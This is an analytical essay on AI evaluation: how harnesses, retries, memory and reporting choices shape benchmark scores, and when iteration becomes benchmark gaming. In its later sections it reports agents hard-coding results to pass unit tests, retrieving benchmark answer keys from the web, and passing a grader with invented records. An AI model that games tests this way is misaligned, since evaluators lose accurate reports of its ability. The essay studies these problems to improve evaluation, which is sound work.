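| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% (15.3) | 91.0% (18.0) | 93.3% (18.9) | 97.9% (26.3) |

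The specialised agent's lead over stop-and-report falls from 18 points with GPT-5.5 to 7 with Sol at maximum effort. But stop-and-report with Sol leaves only 9 points to gain, and the specialised agent gains about three quarters of them, compared with little more than a quarter of the missing points with GPT-5.5. The smaller lead therefore doesn't show that stronger models need less specialised help.

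Scripted restarts alone recover between 34% and 60% of the specialised agent's lead. The task description already includes the instruction to restart after losing and only then, so the script enforces this rule without adding information.

Rodionov can't separate the effect of better procedure from that of extra compute. With Sol at extra high effort, stop-and-report gained 6.5 points with less than 2% more tokens, so extra compute can hardly explain that gain. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, it gained 7.3 points with 52% more tokens, and the specialised agent cost 4.5 times as much as stop-and-report. Extra compute could explain much more of those gains. Better performance may also increase compute use, since an agent that gets further in a game has more levels to play.

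### Information that the model can't see again

If a harness drops a fact that the model can't look up or work out again, more reasoning won't recover it. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested this with short artificial tasks in which the model sees a fact, does some routine work, and later has to choose that fact from ten options. The model can look the fact up again in some tasks but not in others.

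GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost model, always chose correctly when the harness kept the whole conversation. When the harness dropped the oldest messages, Luna still scored 100% if it could look the fact up. If it couldn't, it scored 7.5%, about what guessing would score, even though it used 3.7 times as many reasoning tokens as with the full conversation. Similarly, Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded 200 times out of 200 when it could look the fact up and never when it couldn't.

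A model predictably fails without the fact it needs, but losing old messages did not reduce accuracy when the model could recover the information. A programming agent can usually reopen a file, but a player can't always see an earlier state of a game again, and a model can't reread private reasoning that its harness has discarded. This may be why memory matters so much on ARC-AGI-3 and seems to matter less on Terminal-Bench.

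Lencevicius also broke down the difference between ARC Prize's Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses, which the published GPT-6 Astra scores couldn't do. Gemini 3.8 Flash played four public games with four configurations:

| Old messages | Prompt invites notes | Earlier reasoning kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (Standard) | Yes | No | 9.2% |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1% |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3% |
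| Summarised (Provider Adapter) | No | Yes | 71.8% |

Summarising old messages instead of dropping them closed 86% of the gap, even without keeping the model's earlier private reasoning. Removing the invitation to take notes lowered the score by 27 points, but keeping the private reasoning more than offset this loss. Notes and preserved reasoning may therefore partly substitute for each other.

These figures are rough. Lencevicius chose games where the published gap was large and counted one run per game in each configuration. Two runs of the Standard harness on the same game scored 58% and 18%. Counting a different run for one game would raise the third row to 49.7%. The large gain from summaries is fairly convincing, but it's still uncertain how much preserved reasoning contributes.

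### Is perception the main obstacle?

Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, instead argues that models fail on ARC-AGI-3 because they misread the screen, even though they plan well enough. In one test, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of a maze game. When it saw the grid as numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions without finishing. When it saw a picture, it finished in 12 to 24 actions. Adding a description of the layout brought the count to 12, and also letting it write code brought it to 6. This was a single trial on one level.

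In another test, the model failed a harder level from screenshots but solved it in 6 actions after reading a description of each object's role and the game's rules. This is weak evidence about perception, because working out those roles and rules is a large part of what ARC-AGI-3 tests.

On the public games, 72% of the points that an agent called Sarbloh lost were on levels it never completed. Banwait also attributes these losses to misperception, based on records of play in which Sarbloh kept changing its guess about the goal and drew false conclusions about the rules. Such conclusions can come from misreading the screen, but also from poor reasoning or too little exploration.

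The run behind the 72% figure had Sarbloh's descriptions and annotated maps turned off. It scored 59.4%, and a run with them on scored 63.5%. If misperception had lowered Sarbloh's score by 29 points, a good aid to perception should probably have raised it by more than four. But the comparison is imprecise because other settings also differed and there was only one run of each kind.

Other studies also suggest that perception is not the main obstacle. OpenAI's two memory settings nearly tripled Sol's score, and summaries raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score sevenfold in Lencevicius's experiment. Neither change gave the models better pictures. All of Rodionov's agents received every frame as both text and an image, yet the specialised one scored 8 to 26 points above the baseline. The Duke harness's success on tr87 suggests that Opus 4.6 could read the grids well enough.

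*OPINE-World* (2026) examines failures more directly, using hand-checked records of play. In several games, the agent failed to explore, repeating familiar actions while other objects remained untested. In others, it overlooked plainly visible information. Poor perception therefore causes some failures, and a picture probably helps a great deal when the alternative is thousands of numbers. But the evidence doesn't support treating poor perception as the main cause.

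### Which parts of a harness transfer

The evidence that gains carry over to unfamiliar tasks is strongest for memory. GPT-6 Astra's score on semi-private games rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with memory features that OpenAI had built for general use. Sarbloh's best score on hidden competition games also rose, from 6.06 to 10.98, when Banwait added a persistent store for goals, plans, hypotheses and findings. It rose again to 16.53 with the perception aids, but that version also changed the memory, so the second gain can't be attributed to the perception aids alone.

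The form of the memory also matters. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with a dedicated memory system and 38.4% with plain text files instead. The instructions for modelling the game were otherwise the same.

Code execution also transfers, in the sense that a model can use it to write new programs for each new task. The best evidence comes from the games in Wang, Zhu and colleagues' study, where letting models revise skills and tools as well as memory added 12 to 18 points. The benefit is harder to measure on hidden games, where letting Sarbloh plan and act within the same program raised its score only from 5.14 to 5.65.

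Advice about how to work, such as checking the requirements before finishing or stopping when unsure, transfers to unfamiliar tasks, although the gains are modest. Advice about what a task contains is much less reliable. Sarbloh's harness includes rules for guessing which object the player controls and what the others do. Banwait developed them on two games, where they described the opening screens well. On 23 other games, the rules identified the player's object in 6 of 14 cases and the move counter in 10 of 20. The harness therefore labels the rules' outputs as guesses and suggests a single action to test each one.

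Even practice on closely related tasks can lower scores. Rodionov had agents solve seven tutorial labyrinths, with the maps visible, before the scored one. The tutorials raised Sol's average score by about 2 points at extra high effort but lowered GPT-5.5's by 2 to 9 points.

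## Does an iterating system still show the ability the benchmark was built to test?

An iterating system still shows the ability if it worked out the important steps itself, got only the feedback it would get in real use, and did not use large amounts of anything the test was meant to limit. ARC Prize worries about outside help that raises scores, OpenAI and AISI worry about restrictions that lower them, and Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the Harness Card, object to crediting the model alone for a result it produced with its harness. Each position is partly right, and much of the disagreement comes from wanting to use scores for different things.

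### Three arguments

ARC Prize's argument is about harnesses built for a particular benchmark:

1. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure how well a system handles problems that nobody prepared it for.
2. A harness built for the games contains strategies that a person worked out.
3. The score doesn't separate the person's contribution from the model's.
4. The score therefore partly measures the designer's intelligence.

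The *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies the same reasoning to training. A developer can write strategies into a harness or train a model on many synthetic games of the same kind, and the paper counts both as overfitting. Its standard is a person who arrives at the testing centre without having heard of the games.

OpenAI and AISI start from failures:

1. A failure shows that a model lacks an ability only if the test gave it a fair chance to use that ability.
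2. Small budgets, single submissions and discarded reasoning cause some failures that disappear when testers lift the restriction.
3. People who use models for serious work don't impose these restrictions.
4. A low score under such restrictions can therefore understate what the model can do.

McFadyen and colleagues compare the usual test conditions to "evaluating a human expert under severe time pressure". OpenAI says it trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so the official ARC-AGI-3 harness tested GPT-5.6 Sol under conditions that differed from its training.

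The third argument is about the score itself:

1. A model can act only on what the harness shows it.
2. The same change of harness helps some models more than others, so no fixed share of a score belongs to the model.
3. The score therefore belongs to the combination of model and harness.

People read the same benchmark score as a fact about a model, a sign of the field's progress, or a fact about an agent they might deploy. Zhang and colleagues consider only the last reading well defined under current reporting, but they accept comparisons between models if testers fix the harness or vary it systematically. According to *Doc2Harness* (2026), Yao and colleagues go further and would report ability for each configuration instead of attributing it to the base model alone.

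The first two worries have names in educational testing. The psychologist Samuel Messick used the term construct-irrelevant easiness for cases where something unrelated to the ability being tested makes a test easier, such as a question that gives away its own answer. Construct-irrelevant difficulty is when something unrelated makes the test harder, such as complicated wording in a mathematics test. One benchmark can have both problems, so ARC Prize can be right about custom harnesses while OpenAI is also right about discarded reasoning.

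### Who supplied the missing step?

When a harness raises a score, it has usually helped the model past a step that used to stop it. If the designer worked out that step, ARC Prize's argument applies, because the score partly reflects the designer's intelligence. For example, a rule for recognising which object the player controls does part of what ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test. But if the harness only preserves what the model worked out earlier, the score still reflects only the model's intelligence.

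In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with memory loss who looks things up in a notebook he always carries. They argued that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for other people, and should count as part of his mind. By that argument, the reasoning a model preserves in its own notes is part of the system under test. The argument would not cover a notebook in which a friend had written the answers.

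Human exams raise the same issue. Scratch paper helps candidates keep track of their own work, and few examiners object to it. A calculator ruins a test of mental arithmetic but hardly affects a test of whether someone can set up an equation. Extra time matters if speed is part of what the exam measures. Many schools give dyslexic pupils more time in history exams because those exams aren't meant to test reading speed. A resit with new questions gives candidates another chance, but a resit with the same questions also lets them rule out answers that lost marks. A coach who tells candidates which method to use is doing part of the exam for them.

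In July 2025, just after AI systems reached the gold-medal score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the mathematician Terence Tao, who won an IMO gold medal as a boy, drew a comparison with easier versions of the contest. IMO contestants are secondary school students who work alone with pen and paper and have four and a half hours for three problems on each of two days. The blog post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces Tao's list of ways to make this easier. The team leader could allow several days per problem, reword the questions, provide textbooks and software, let the six students work together, steer them away from dead ends, or submit only the best of their solutions.

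The students would still have written every solution. But Tao thought some of these conditions could let a team reliably win gold even if it might not reliably win bronze under normal ones. He therefore warned against simple comparisons between AI systems, or between AI systems and contestants, when the competing teams choose their own test conditions.

The items on Tao's list change the meaning of a result in different ways. For example, the team leader who picks the best solution is often a professional mathematician and so adds expertise that the students lack, while a model that chooses among its own drafts gets no such help.

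Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* compares this use of many drafts to several students working separately and then picking the best solution together. One student making several attempts would be a closer comparison, because all the drafts come from the same network with the same knowledge. The article is right that contestants might also do better if they could do the same.

### The 2025 Olympiad

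OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points by solving the first five of the six IMO problems. OpenAI said that its model worked within the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and three former medallists graded the proofs. Google DeepMind said, in an announcement quoted on Simon Willison's blog, that its system explored several solutions in parallel before answering. The company had also given it a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and general advice on approaching IMO problems.

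The president of the IMO confirmed Google DeepMind's score. But according to Scientific American, he said that the organisation could not validate the companies' methods or how much computation they had used. Both companies published their proofs, so outsiders can check them, but outsiders have to take the companies' word for the conditions. The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) asks for an arbiter outside the companies to set those conditions.

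A third result is better documented because its code and prompts are public. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a harness in which one model writes a proof, checks it and revises it. To check a proof, the model acts as an IMO grader. It quotes each flawed passage and classifies it as a critical error or a gap in the justification. If it finds a gap, it assumes the step is true and checks whether the rest of the proof is valid.

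The harness solved five of the six problems with each of three existing models. Without it, the researchers' comparison figures come from choosing the best of 32 candidate solutions:

| Model | Best of 32 candidates | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |

(The paper converts the five solutions to about 85.7%, but five full solutions are worth 35 of 42 points, or 83.3%.)

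The model did all the mathematics in the final version, but in early experiments Huang and Yang had told Gemini to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. They later removed these hints without changing anything else, and Gemini still solved both problems, though this took more computation. They conclude that the hints saved computation without giving the model a new capability. That seems right for a system with plenty of computation available. In a timed exam, a hint that saves an hour can decide whether a candidate finishes, so the early results with hints were not a fair comparison with contestants.

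The harness also worked on a contest that its designers had not seen. After they released the code, the independent evaluators MathArena ran it on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone, which would have placed it 92nd among 434 contestants, and 94.5% with the harness, which would have placed it third. The designers contributed a routine of writing, checking and correcting a proof, which is useful well beyond the IMO. The results are good evidence that Gemini could already find the ideas and needed a better procedure to turn them into complete proofs. They don't show that the procedure beats an equal amount of plain sampling, because the comparisons did not use equal compute.

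The IMO score was too coarse to rank these systems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the 2025 contest had only one hard problem, which was exceptionally hard. The two companies' systems and all three of Huang and Yang's models solved the other five problems and failed that one, so they could have differed greatly in ability and still received the same score.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's objections but argues that they matter mainly for comparing systems of similar strength. Nearly all secondary school students would still score zero even with almost all the advantages on Tao's list. This is a good reply to the claim that generous conditions alone explain the result.

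Later results make contest conditions seem less important for judging mathematical ability. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem, by July 2026. No team leader could have supplied the answer, because nobody had it, and the number of drafts the model discarded doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. Contest questions are still easier to prepare for than open problems. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports full marks on the theory part of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, but the questions had been public for about eight months by then.

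### Would the feedback exist in real use?

OpenAI and AISI's argument works best when the conditions that raise a score also exist outside the test, and hacking is the clearest case. An attacker can see whether an attack has worked, so telling the model when it has succeeded gives it no information an attacker would lack. On Humanity's Last Exam, that feedback comes from an answer key, so the 50% that AISI's models reached with it doesn't predict how they would do on questions nobody has answered yet.

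In medicine, the number of submissions can matter even when the model gets no feedback. If a system gives a patient bad advice and then good advice, the patient may already have followed the bad advice. Crediting the best of several answers therefore changes what a medical benchmark tests, but letting the model reconsider privately before it replies does not.

Without feedback, a system also has to judge when its answer is good enough. McFadyen and colleagues included runs without feedback partly to isolate this ability. OpenAI's model submitted nothing for the sixth IMO problem, and one of its developers said the model "knew" it had no correct solution. On the same problem, Huang and Yang's harness produced a flawed proof with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both might earn almost no points at the IMO, but a mathematician would much rather have OpenAI's model, because a convincing false proof can take hours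 to check. A test with feedback on whether each answer is right doesn't measure this difference.

The purpose of the test also determines which kind of error is worse. A government that wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do should worry more about testing with too small a budget. It may learn more about poorer attackers from low-budget scores, which is one reason McFadyen and colleagues want results at both high and low budgets. A hospital choosing a system should worry more about generous test conditions that its staff can't reproduce.

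### Success or efficiency

Retries can invalidate a test of efficiency even when they don't affect a test of success. A proof found on the fortieth attempt is still a proof. But if a benchmark measures how little a system needs to learn something, the failed attempts are part of what it needed, at least if they used up the resource being measured.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper lists data, time, computation and risk as resources that an intelligent system should use sparingly. It makes an "opinionated decision" to represent all four by the number of moves in the game. Moves are a reasonable measure of data and risk, since every move reveals something and might lose the game, but they don't measure computation.

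Whether people or an AI system look more efficient can depend on which resource is measured. With its memory features, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than people but cost far more per game than ARC Prize paid its human testers. Most of that pay was for the testers' time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent at electricity prices. All of these comparisons are valid, but ARC-AGI-3 is designed to compare only the number of moves.

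Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds the same problem in arguments about artificial general intelligence. Some definitions are based on how well a system performs, while Chollet's is based on how efficiently it learns. The paper treats these as different quantities, so more evidence about one can't settle a dispute about the other. Its test case is the claim that current systems are generally intelligent because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a performance-based definition supported the claim. One person chose and scored the definitions, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts are less useful than the distinction between performance and learning efficiency.

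### When a method moves behind the interface

All of this assumes that testers can tell the model from the harness, but the boundary can move, as it did with step-by-step reasoning. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the method began as outside researchers' software around GPT-3, became an internal project at OpenAI, and reached customers as part of the model o1. The model now did without being asked what had previously required prompting. The paper credits DeepMind with the original research, but the 2022 study that made the method famous came from Google's Brain team, which merged with DeepMind the following year.

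Training a method into a model changes what a score means. A model that has learned to reason step by step can do so on a task for which nobody has written a prompt, so its score is better evidence of what the network itself can do. The developers' ingenuity still contributes, but in Chollet's formula it is now part of the model's priors, the knowledge it starts with. This doesn't undermine the score if the method is as general as writing out intermediate steps, but it does if the model has practised on thousands of copies of the test.

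Moving a harness to the provider's computers doesn't change what the score means. Suppose a developer's script asks a model for 32 drafts, has the model compare them and returns the best. If the provider runs the same script on its own servers and sells it as a premium mode, the drafts are hidden, but the network, the answers and the amount of computation stay the same. Yet ARC Prize would treat the developer's version as a harness and could test the provider's version as a model.

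The *ARC-AGI-3* paper acknowledges that a provider's service is a black box that might use its own tools. ARC Prize tries to limit the risk by testing only commercial services that earn more than $10 million a month. It reasons that a company with that many paying customers is under pressure to build something generally useful. The precaution is sensible, but a company can still train a model on ARC-like puzzles without making it worse for its customers.

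Where a method is implemented is therefore only a rough guide to whether it is general. Retained reasoning is useful for almost any long task, but ARC Prize's first official harness left it out. Google DeepMind's own setup for its IMO system included advice specific to that contest. ARC Prize's argument is against special preparation and applies equally on both sides of the interface, although in practice outsiders can inspect only one of them.

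### What it takes to have a capability

Philosophers distinguish between having an ability and having the opportunity to use it. A pianist in a room without a piano still has the ability to play, but not the opportunity. OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3 is essentially that the official harness removed the opportunity. That slightly overstates the problem, since Astra could still do fairly well in the Standard harness by writing good notes.

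Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin proposed in 2024 that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. Because success has to be reliable, one correct answer in 10,000 attempts doesn't qualify unless the system can also pick it out. Because the definition assumes the model is trying, some harnesses can reveal an ability without adding to it. For example, a prompt to keep working may only get the model to make a proper attempt.

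This account still requires deciding which conditions are normal, because almost anyone can win at chess if a strong enough program tells them what to play. OpenAI would choose the conditions in which it trains and sells its models. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended standard settings as necessary for fair comparisons. Experiments can show how much a score changes between these conditions, but not which conditions are normal.

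Aguilera Briones recommends asking who sets a standard and what they stand to gain from it. OpenAI benefits from a standard that favours its own products, which is a reason to check its argument carefully but doesn't make the argument wrong.

It is also unclear whether the capability belongs to the model or only to the model and harness together. Every exam takes place under particular conditions, but we credit people with abilities because those abilities show up under many different conditions, and the same can be true of models. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested seven models with three harnesses. On a set of hard tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Averaged over the models, no two harnesses differed. Scores like these can reasonably count as facts about the models.

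In other cases, even naming both the model and the harness is too vague. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the software that connects it to the benchmark) and 73.4% with a full one. It also cites research showing that popular harnesses get more than two new versions a day, so a score for "this model in this harness" may describe a combination that nobody can run anymore. Zhang and colleagues are right that every score comes from a model and a harness together, but how informative it is about the model depends on how well it holds up when the harness changes.

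The table below applies these distinctions to the main aims of the benchmarks discussed so far. It lists many kinds of iteration as harmless for one aim and harmful for another.

| What the test is meant to measure | Iteration that preserves the meaning | Iteration that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning an unfamiliar game in few moves (ARC-AGI-3) | Private reasoning; memory of the system's own play | A designer's strategies for the games; practice on the same games |
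| Inferring a rule from a few examples (ARC-AGI-1 and 2) | Checking candidate rules on the demonstrations, with the cost reported | Exhaustive search; training on large numbers of near-copies |
| Expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam) | Longer thinking; voting among the model's own answers | Web search; being told which answers are wrong |
| Ability to solve a mathematical problem at all (FrontierMath) | Any number of drafts; code; a proof checker | Hints from someone who knows the solution; an answer key that picks the best draft |
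| Performance relative to human contestants (IMO) | Rough work and self-checking within the time limit | Extra time; outside advice; an expert who selects the solution |
| Usefulness for programming (SWE-Bench Pro) | Retries using tests that a programmer would also have | Feedback from the benchmark's hidden tests |
| What a well-funded attacker could do (AISI's hacking tasks) | Large budgets; repeated attempts; seeing whether an attack worked | Hints about the target that an attacker wouldn't have |
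| Quality of a single piece of medical advice (HealthBench) | Private revision before one final reply | Credit for the best of several replies |
| Which of two models is better | The same iteration for both, or several harnesses tried with each | A better harness or a larger budget for only one of them |

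## When does iteration become benchmark gaming?

Iteration becomes gaming when it raises a score without improving the ability people will think the score measures, and the published account doesn't give them enough information to tell. AISI allowed its models up to 999 submissions per question, which would be unacceptable in an exam. But it published the rule and reported results with and without oracle feedback, so readers can choose the result relevant to their question. If a company did the same runs and announced only the 50% on Humanity's Last Exam as its models' accuracy on expert questions, it would be gaming the benchmark.

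Whether a score is misleading is a separate question from whether anyone intended it to be. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* sets different penalties for reward hacking and cheating on its public leaderboard of command-line agents. The maintainers define reward hacking as a model exploiting a loophole to pass a task without showing the intended ability, and they score that attempt zero. If they find cheating, they remove the whole submission and decide case by case whether the organisation may submit again. An honest mistake can also produce a misleading score, which distorts a ranking just as much.

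### Answer keys and test items inside the harness

Some harnesses use the benchmark's answer key to decide when to stop retrying. The clearest documented case is in the pre-2025 self-correction papers that Huang and colleagues re-examined. RefineBench and AISI's study also used the key, but both labelled this as feedback.

Test questions can also end up in the prompt. τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, comes with an example-based agent that shows the model some sample conversations before each task. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran this agent on τ-bench's airline tasks for HAL, their public leaderboard. They had already spent about $1,000 when they learned, from a language model's search of the logs, that the file of examples contained items from the test set. The accuracy figures alone would not have revealed this. They threw out all of the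 agent's results, and HAL's page for the benchmark, *TAU-bench Airline*, dates the removal to 8 December 2025. The HAL team had used the official code as supplied, so the gaming was unintentional.

HAL's own archive also contains answers. τ-bench's grader replays the reference solution in the software environment the agent used. Yangze Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that the environment adds the replayed steps to its list of the agent's actions. These steps appear in 68% of HAL's 2,334 public records for the airline tasks. In 58 records, the agent used no tools, yet the record shows the complete reference solution. A developer who trained a model on these records as examples of agent behavior would unknowingly be training it on the answers.

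### ARC Prize's two kinds of overfitting

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting means building an agent with knowledge of certain games and then testing it on the same games. The developer might train a model on them or write a harness with them in mind. Domain-specific overfitting means building an agent to play ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training it on many synthetic lookalikes or giving it strategies that suit the format.

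ARC Prize's replay harness is an extreme case of the first kind. It scores 100% on all 25 public games by playing back moves that people made on them, but it would have no moves to play on a game without a recording. The score depends only on completing each level in few enough moves, so a recording of good play is enough, and the agent doesn't have to explore, find the goal or even look at the screen.

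Hidden games expose this kind of overfitting immediately, but they are much less effective against the second kind, because practice on enough similar games can raise scores on the hidden ones too. A tester can check for the second kind by changing the format or by making the hidden tasks qualitatively different from the published ones. ARC Prize tried the latter by giving its private games mechanics that overlap little with those in the public set.

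Whether domain-specific preparation is a fault depends on what the score is used to claim. A company that trains a model on thousands of programming problems before a programming benchmark has prepared it in much the same way, and few customers would mind, because they want a model that programs well. ARC Prize objects because it wants to test unprepared systems. The replay harness cannot be defended as useful preparation, since it would not help even someone who only wanted to win more games of this type.

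### The best of ten equal harnesses

A developer can also mislead people by trying many versions and publishing the best result, even if every run follows the rules. Suppose a team builds ten harnesses that are equally good, so that each would solve 50% of tasks in the long run. The team tries them all on the same 100 tasks. The standard deviation of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points, so 45% and 55% would both be unremarkable. The highest of ten independent results lies, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. The best harness will therefore score about 58% (50 + 1.54 × 5 = 57.7), and it has about a one in four chance of reaching 60%. If the team ran the winner again on fresh tasks, its expected score would be 50%.

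The size of the illusion depends on how many versions the team tries and how many tasks it uses:

| Equal harnesses tried | Expected best score, 100 tasks | Expected best score, 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 50.9% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 51.8% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 52.4% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 54.0% |

These figures assume that the harnesses' errors are independent, but harnesses around the same model tend to fail the same tasks, which makes their scores more similar. If the correlation between the scores were 0.5, the best of ten would score about 55%, which would still beat an honest rival who ran one harness once and got 52%.

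Choosing the best version is ordinary engineering when the versions really differ. Only the part of the difference due to luck inflates the score, and a team can remove that inflation by choosing the version on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another, as Yao and colleagues did with Harness-Bench.

OpenAI says in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra that the scores are "the maximum at any effort", which amounts to reporting the best of several runs. On ARC-AGI-3, the six runs with OpenAI's memory features ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% and averaged 98.3%, so picking the best one added at most about 1.6 points. The 45-point difference between low and maximum effort in the Standard harness is far too large to be luck, and reporting the higher setting is reasonable if customers can use it too.

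Customers can't always buy the version of a model that earned the benchmark score. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing results for Llama 4 that came from an internal version instead of the one it released. Meta denied boosting its scores, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Fortune's Emily Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. Running the internal version on fresh tasks would not reveal this problem, because the published score may be accurate for that version, which is a different model from the one released.

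### Answers from the web and other loopholes

An agent with internet access may find a benchmark's official answers while working on its tasks. Kapoor and colleagues analysed 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks and found eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, where an agent had located the official answer. It was either in the dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, or in a paper. According to Terminal-Bench, solutions on the internet are the most common loophole on its leaderboard.

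A web research task is supposed to involve searching, but looking up the benchmark's answer key is gaming, even if the key is publicly available. Similarly, a student in an open-book exam may use any textbook but not the examiner's marking scheme.

*Glasseek* (2026), a study of agents that answer hard questions by searching the web, separates answers that a model memorised during training from answers it finds during the test. To detect the latter, software flags searches and page requests aimed at the benchmark or at sites likely to host it, and a language model checks whether the retrieved text closely matches the question. The study counts a leak only when both signals agree. It also compares accuracy on the affected tasks with and without blocking, because an agent that found a leaked answer might have solved the task anyway, and subtracting every leaked success could understate its ability.

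Other loopholes are in the grading. Kapoor and colleagues found several agents that wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass unit tests, instead of computing them. In ComtradeBench, the trade-data test, the original grader checked the format of a submission and its report, but never compared the records with the true ones. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues submitted invented records with a tidy report and scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as with the correct records. An empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648.

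Retries make such loopholes more dangerous, because a harness that revises a program until the tests pass will accept any version that passes, whether it is a solution or a trick. The pass rate doesn't show which it was, though the transcript often does. NIST warns that cheating may become a larger threat as models get better at finding new ways to do it, and it recommends that evaluators develop methods for reviewing how a system solved each task.

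### Scores from unequal conditions

A table in OpenAI's launch post lists Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote explains that Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, which changes two settings, and that the changes "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". The footnote is accurate but omits that the other two scores came from the official harness, so readers could easily compare all three as if they came from the same setup, which is the comparison TNW had to correct.

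Time limits can create the same problem less visibly. *Benchmarks as Software*, a case study of Terminal-Bench 2.1, reports that switching from OpenAI's Codex harness to Terminus-2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points with the same OpenAI model. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, which suggests that the lower scores were due to the time limit rather than the agent's ability. A leaderboard that listed both results without the time limit would make one harness look far less capable than it is.

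Even the grading can differ between two systems. HAL ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with both a general-purpose harness and one written for the benchmark. On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, the general harness scored 13 points lower. Being general appeared to make an agent much worse at these tasks.

Liu traced this gap to how conversations ended. τ-bench grades a conversation only after a formal ending, such as a transfer to a human agent or a stop signal from the simulated customer. The general harness often sent a closing message and exited without triggering a formal ending. As a result, the grader checked only 51% of its conversations, against 98% for the other harness, and HAL stored the ungraded ones as failures. When Liu graded those from the saved records using the benchmark's own rule, the general harness's score rose from 30% to 43%, level with the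 other harness.

The corrected score somewhat overstates the general harness's abilities. Most of the gain came from tasks where an agent passes as long as it leaves the database unchanged, and on tasks that required a change the score rose only from 28% to 33%. But the other harness had always benefited from the same lenient rule. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error and now mark the general harness's scores as a lower bound. Two other benchmarks also support their broader finding that specialised harnesses beat general ones, with the specialised harness winning 9 of 12 comparisons on one and 11 of 12 on the other.

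Liu also found that HAL had counted some model calls twice, which doubled the token count in 70 of 134 runs but left 46 correct. HAL lists one Claude Opus 4.1 run at $149.98, but it cost $74.99. The $1,577 and $171 figures for the web-browsing agents also come from HAL, so the ratio between them is uncertain. Even if HAL double-counted only the more expensive agent, that agent still cost more than four times as much as the other and scored slightly lower.

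### The edits to OpenAI's launch figures

OpenAI published its Astra post shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon with different numbers. The company would not disclose why it had withdrawn the post, but said that the reason had nothing to do with the benchmark figures. Forlini compared archived copies and found a series of changes, some of which OpenAI later reversed:

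| Figure | First version | Changed to | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
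| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |

A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the published post first gave 99.99% and later 99.9%. ARC Prize's results include both 98.6%, at maximum reasoning effort, and 99.9%, at high effort. OpenAI therefore seems to have switched from reporting the run with the most reasoning effort to reporting the one with the best score.

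OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes so the figures reflected its best estimate. Variation of that size would explain most of the changes in the table, but not Fable 5.1's fall of almost ten points on FrontierMath, which briefly doubled Astra's lead over it from 9.8 points to 19.6.

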